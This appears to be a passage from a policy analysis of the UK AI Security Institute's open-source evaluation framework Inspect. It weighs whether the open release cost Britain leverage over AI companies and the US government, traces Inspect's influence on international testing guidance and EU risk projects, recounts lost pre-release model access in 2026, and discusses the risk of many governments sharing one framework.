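Nobody seems to have published an argument that Inspect itself reduces the state's leverage, but critics of the institute's dependence on voluntary access have made much of the case for one. Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power*, wrote that the institute had seen models early through "a system of patronage" that depended on the good grace of American companies and, officials now suspected, of the US government. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, praised the AI Security Institute's technical ability but wanted a regulator that could compel companies to provide access, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

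A reconstruction of the argument might run like this:

1. AI companies and other governments needed a good framework for testing agents.
2. The institute had one that they couldn't easily get elsewhere.
3. It could have asked for something in exchange, such as guaranteed access before each release.
4. Instead it gave the framework to everyone, including rival states and competing evaluators, and let outsiders take over much of the work.
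5. When its access came under threat in 2026, it had less to bargain with.

The critics don't necessarily want closed software. The Ada Lovelace Institute calls for legal power, and Dacombe wants Britain to make more of its soft power, which could equally be a reason to give tools away.

The institute probably couldn't have exchanged Inspect for early access to companies' models, which is the main reason the argument that open release reduced the state's leverage fails. If a company had needed ten engineers for a year to build something similar, at £250,000 each, it would have spent £2.5 million, a small sum for a leading AI company. Early access carries risk as well as expense, because the company has to expose an unreleased product to outsiders who may find something that delays the launch. A company that didn't want to give access would have built its own framework, as Apollo and METR,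 which are far smaller, had already done.

Keeping the code private wouldn't have given Britain much leverage over the American government either. If CAISI had needed permission to use Inspect, ministers could have threatened to withdraw that permission in September 2026. CAISI would have lost some time and moved to another framework, and Britain would have damaged its most important testing partnership.

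The part about competing evaluators is more convincing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute faces growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits. A company that wants an outside opinion on a new model can now ask METR, which uses the institute's framework, and avoid dealing with a foreign government. The institute has therefore made testing easier for its competitors. But METR and Apollo were testing models before they adopted Inspect, so the framework probably helps newcomers more. The institute also wanted more people to test models because it couldn't test them all itself, so it had to accept some competition.

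Rival states can use Inspect too, and the institute might never find out. They would gain a convenient way to run and record tests, though a state that can train an advanced model can also write software to test it. They would not gain the institute's private test questions or its best methods for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities.

The institute has lost some control to outsiders, given how much of the work Meridian Labs does, but this would have happened even more easily with closed code. A contractor who builds a private system may be the only person who understands it. With public code, the institute can at least look for another maintainer among the people who already use it.

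### What companies and governments want from the institute

Both arguments assume that Inspect was valuable enough to win allies or extract concessions. A third view is that evaluation frameworks were never scarce, and that leverage comes from access to models, unpublished tests, expertise and computing power. No one seems to have set out this view in full. Cavanaugh and Camilleri come close when they call the institute's technical staff its most critical asset, although they also make the strongest case for Inspect's influence.

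The AI Security Institute's collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI shows why a company might want help from its experts. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* explains that the institute's experts look for vulnerabilities in the companies' models and help strengthen their safeguards. The companies get skilled attackers who will report a weakness to them before criminals find it. Inspect may help these experts organise their work, but downloading it doesn't give a newcomer their skills.

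Some of the institute's senior people would be especially hard to replace. The AI Security Institute lists leaders who previously ran teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and says its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. A company that works with the institute gets technical help from people who know the industry, and perhaps more attention from government. Few non-profits can match the institute's budget or its priority access to computing power.

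The institute's unpublished tests are also scarce, because a company can't run them without the institute's cooperation. The European Commission has reached a similar view about its own work under the AI Act. In a tender described in its *Artificial Intelligence Act*, it sought contractors to develop evaluation tools that would be private to the Commission. Five of the tender's six lots covered particular risks, such as cyber attacks and loss of control. The contractors might still run these tools on a public framework.

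Unlike the institute's other sources of influence, access to models depends on companies. That access helps make the institute useful to others, because a foreign government has more reason to consult people who have already tested a model than people who have to wait for its release. If the institute loses access, it learns less and has less to tell its partners.

This third view fits the evidence best, though it undervalues Inspect a little. Some good engineers want to work on software that people outside government will use, and public code lets the institute see how contributors work before offering them a job. Inspect can therefore help the institute recruit and keep people with scarce expertise, even if the code wins no concessions.

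A larger weakness is that scarce assets don't always produce leverage where it is needed. In September 2026 the institute still had its staff, money and private tests, but none of these stopped the White House from intervening, because the institute's expertise mattered more to the companies than to the officials pressuring them.

Where AI companies are based seems to matter far more to a government's leverage than who owns the testing tools. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (May 2026) reported that the US government had reached testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and had updated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. A few months later, the US government, which had borrowed Britain's testing software, could decide when the British government would see new models.

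### Signs of influence on standards

In July 2026 the international testing network completed its first guidance on good practice, which gives some idea of whose methods other governments have accepted. That guidance, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), names Inspect in four places. The network's members recommend it as a source of ready-made benchmarks and as a way to build tests from interchangeable parts. They also say that such frameworks reduce programming errors and make results easier to repeat, and their glossary gives Inspect as an example.

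Singapore's Moonshot appears next to Inspect in all four mentions. These may be lists of tools that member governments had built, not assessments of how good or widely used each one was, so they are weak evidence that Inspect has become a standard.

American influence on the guidance is easier to see. The members write that they built "most notably" on NIST AI 800-2, American guidance on benchmark tests, and refer readers to it about ten times. NIST had already said in February 2026 that the network's preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, and that CAISI would continue to advocate for American interests.

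British ideas are most visible in the advice on elicitation, which refers readers to the institute's published protocol. The members suggest dividing a test's items into three separate groups:

- two to five items for early experiments
- 70–80% of the items for adjusting prompts and settings
- 20–30% for the final score, which testers shouldn't look at until the adjustments are finished

A tester who adjusts prompts on the same items used to calculate the score will probably overstate the model's ability. The advice to use separate items is useful in any framework, and the institute could have published it without releasing any code. The institute's clearest contribution to the guidance may therefore have been a written method rather than Inspect.

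Britain's role in the network could also explain some of the attention. According to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, Britain had become the network's coordinator, which includes helping to guide work on shared methods. AISI reports that members saw its Engineering Playbook at their meeting in Seoul, when the guidance came out. A coordinator can get its tools onto the agenda even if few members use them. Publication still mattered, because the members could hardly have recommended Inspect to private evaluators who weren't allowed to have it.

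### British software and European law

Outside projects that try to turn European law into tests, such as COMPL-AI, now also use Inspect, as Interoperable Europe had suggested.

Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, used Inspect to build a public index of AI risks. They sorted 19 benchmarks under the four systemic risks in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They tested 18 models on 1,188 items, including reworded versions and simulated situations in which the model was doing a job. Safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points when the index used the model's worst response to each item instead of the average.

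The projects show that researchers find Inspect useful for this work, but neither determines whether a company has complied with the law. Emmerson and colleagues say their index isn't a complete measure of legal compliance. The Recursive, a technology news site, reported that a European Commission spokesman welcomed COMPL-AI as a first step towards turning the Act into technical requirements. However, he was commenting on the first version, which didn't use Inspect, so his remarks can't count as approval of the British framework.

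These projects also show the limits of setting standards through software. The EU decided which risks matter, and the researchers chose the benchmarks. Inspect affected how they ran the tests and recorded the results. If both teams had used another framework, some scores would have differed, but the code of practice would still have listed the same four risks.

### Access to models before and after the release

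Early access is the most valuable thing the institute gets from AI companies, so a change in access after Inspect's release could be a sign that the institute has gained or lost leverage.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Leading AI companies agree at Bletchley Park to collaborate on safety tests |
| May 2024 | The institute publishes Inspect and its first test results |
| Later, by an undated post | The institute reports several tests before release and the start of joint testing with its American counterpart |
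| 9 September 2026 | News that Anthropic has withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute |
| 24 September 2026 | News that the White House has asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models |
| 11 October 2026 | News that the White House has reversed its request |

The AI Security Institute's access seems to have grown after it released Inspect. The institute's undated post lists the framework and pre-release tests among its early achievements. A supporter of openness could argue that companies trusted the institute more once they could read its code, but the increase could instead have come from its rapid hiring, its agreement to work with the American government or its work following up the promises made at Bletchley Park.

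*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes the first time Anthropic left the institute out of testing one of its models before release. Two weeks later, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House wanted a US review of new models before the institute tested them. An American official explained, "Because they're American companies." The US government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before the companies shared new models with partners.

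The White House had dropped its request by 11 October, according to a newspaper report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days of lost access, from the news of the request to the news of its reversal. For Anthropic's models, the loss lasted at least a month, because Mythos 5.1 was already unavailable on 9 September.

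Inspect was free before, during and after this episode, so its licence can't explain why access disappeared and came back. Openness could still affect leverage, though. A less open institute might have lost access for longer or never lost it, and there is no way to test either possibility.

The other signs of influence could also have other causes. The network's guidance appeared while Britain was coordinator and after years of joint testing, and the European projects began when many researchers already needed better tools for testing agents. Singapore has also published its tools and the Commission wants private ones, but their laws, markets and relations with Washington differ too much for a comparison to isolate the effect of open code. COMPL-AI comes closest to a before-and-after comparison, but its team updated its choice of benchmarks at about the same time.

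Adopters' accounts of what they would have done without Inspect would be subjective, but they would be better evidence of influence than a count of mentions in official documents. The institute could ask a new foreign partner which parts of its own testing method it copied, which it had already planned, and whether using Inspect led to any joint work.

A change in the law could make bargaining less important. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing in August 2026 without ruling out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. The government later proposed powers to test companies' systems, but those powers might conflict with American orders. Stan mentions that earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A company given contradictory orders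 by London and Washington would probably follow its own government's.

### The danger of relying on one framework

If the argument for influence is right and Inspect becomes the usual way to test models, its mistakes will matter more. Abbas and colleagues warned in 2025 that a central collection of tests could become a single point of failure and spread errors through the whole field, and that standardisation might discourage people from inventing better methods. They reported no cases of either. Their warning was about the collection, but it applies even more strongly to the framework, because every test in the collection runs on it.

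Sharing an evaluation framework can make two governments more likely to miss the same danger. Suppose both test the same dangerous model, and each uses a framework with a 5% chance of containing a fault that hides the danger. If the frameworks are different and their faults are independent, the chance that both governments miss the danger is 0.25%. If they share a framework, the chance is 5%, which is 20 times as high, and their matching results would look like confirmation.

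The real difference would be smaller, because separate frameworks can use the same faulty dataset or mishandle a company's service in the same way. Even so, the prompt-order fault that Inspect's developers fixed in October 2026 could have changed the scores of everyone who ran the affected tests. Joint tests are a good way for the institute and CAISI to check each other's judgement, but a weaker check on the software if both use Inspect.

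A common framework could also narrow what people test. Inspect makes it easy to run a thousand questions with automatic grading. Testing whether a chatbot helps a beginner do dangerous laboratory work requires people, time and careful supervision, and good software does little to reduce these demands. The network's members warn in their guidance that automation can create "selection pressure" towards abilities that machines can easily score. A government with a fixed budget may then have many results on coding and very few on how people use AI.

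The AI Security Institute has not limited itself entirely to the kinds of tests in Inspect's catalogue. It also highlights its large-scale experiments, published in *Science*, on how conversational AI persuades people. Smaller organisations that learn testing mainly from the catalogue may not look as far beyond it.

Choices made for convenience can spread in the same way. Abbas and colleagues did not tailor their prompts to each model they compared. This kept the conditions consistent, but they acknowledged that a standard prompt may suit some models better than others. If dozens of organisations copied that choice, a model that needed different prompting could look weak in all their evaluations, and people might take the agreement as strong evidence that it was weak.

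The usual reply, which Allaire has also made, is that open code makes mistakes easier to find. This is partly right. Outsiders have found faults in Inspect's log viewer, and a private framework shared by several governments would carry the same danger with fewer people able to look for mistakes. But code that anyone can read may still have parts that no outsider has checked, and two people had submitted most of the proposed changes to Inspect by 2025. Some faults are also hard to spot by reading, because each line looks reasonable and the fault appears only with a particular model.

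METR found a better way to check results when it ran the same models and tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect. If two independently written frameworks give different results, someone can investigate why. This requires a second framework, and METR is winding down Vivaria's development. When an organisation retires its own framework, it saves money but makes future comparisons a little harder.

Governments can keep some of this protection without maintaining two complete systems. Before an important decision about a model, they could rerun a small sample of the tests in Harbor or in a short program written by someone who hasn't worked on Inspect. The sample should include tests the model failed as well as tests it passed, because a fault that makes a dangerous model look weak would cause some passes to be recorded as failures.
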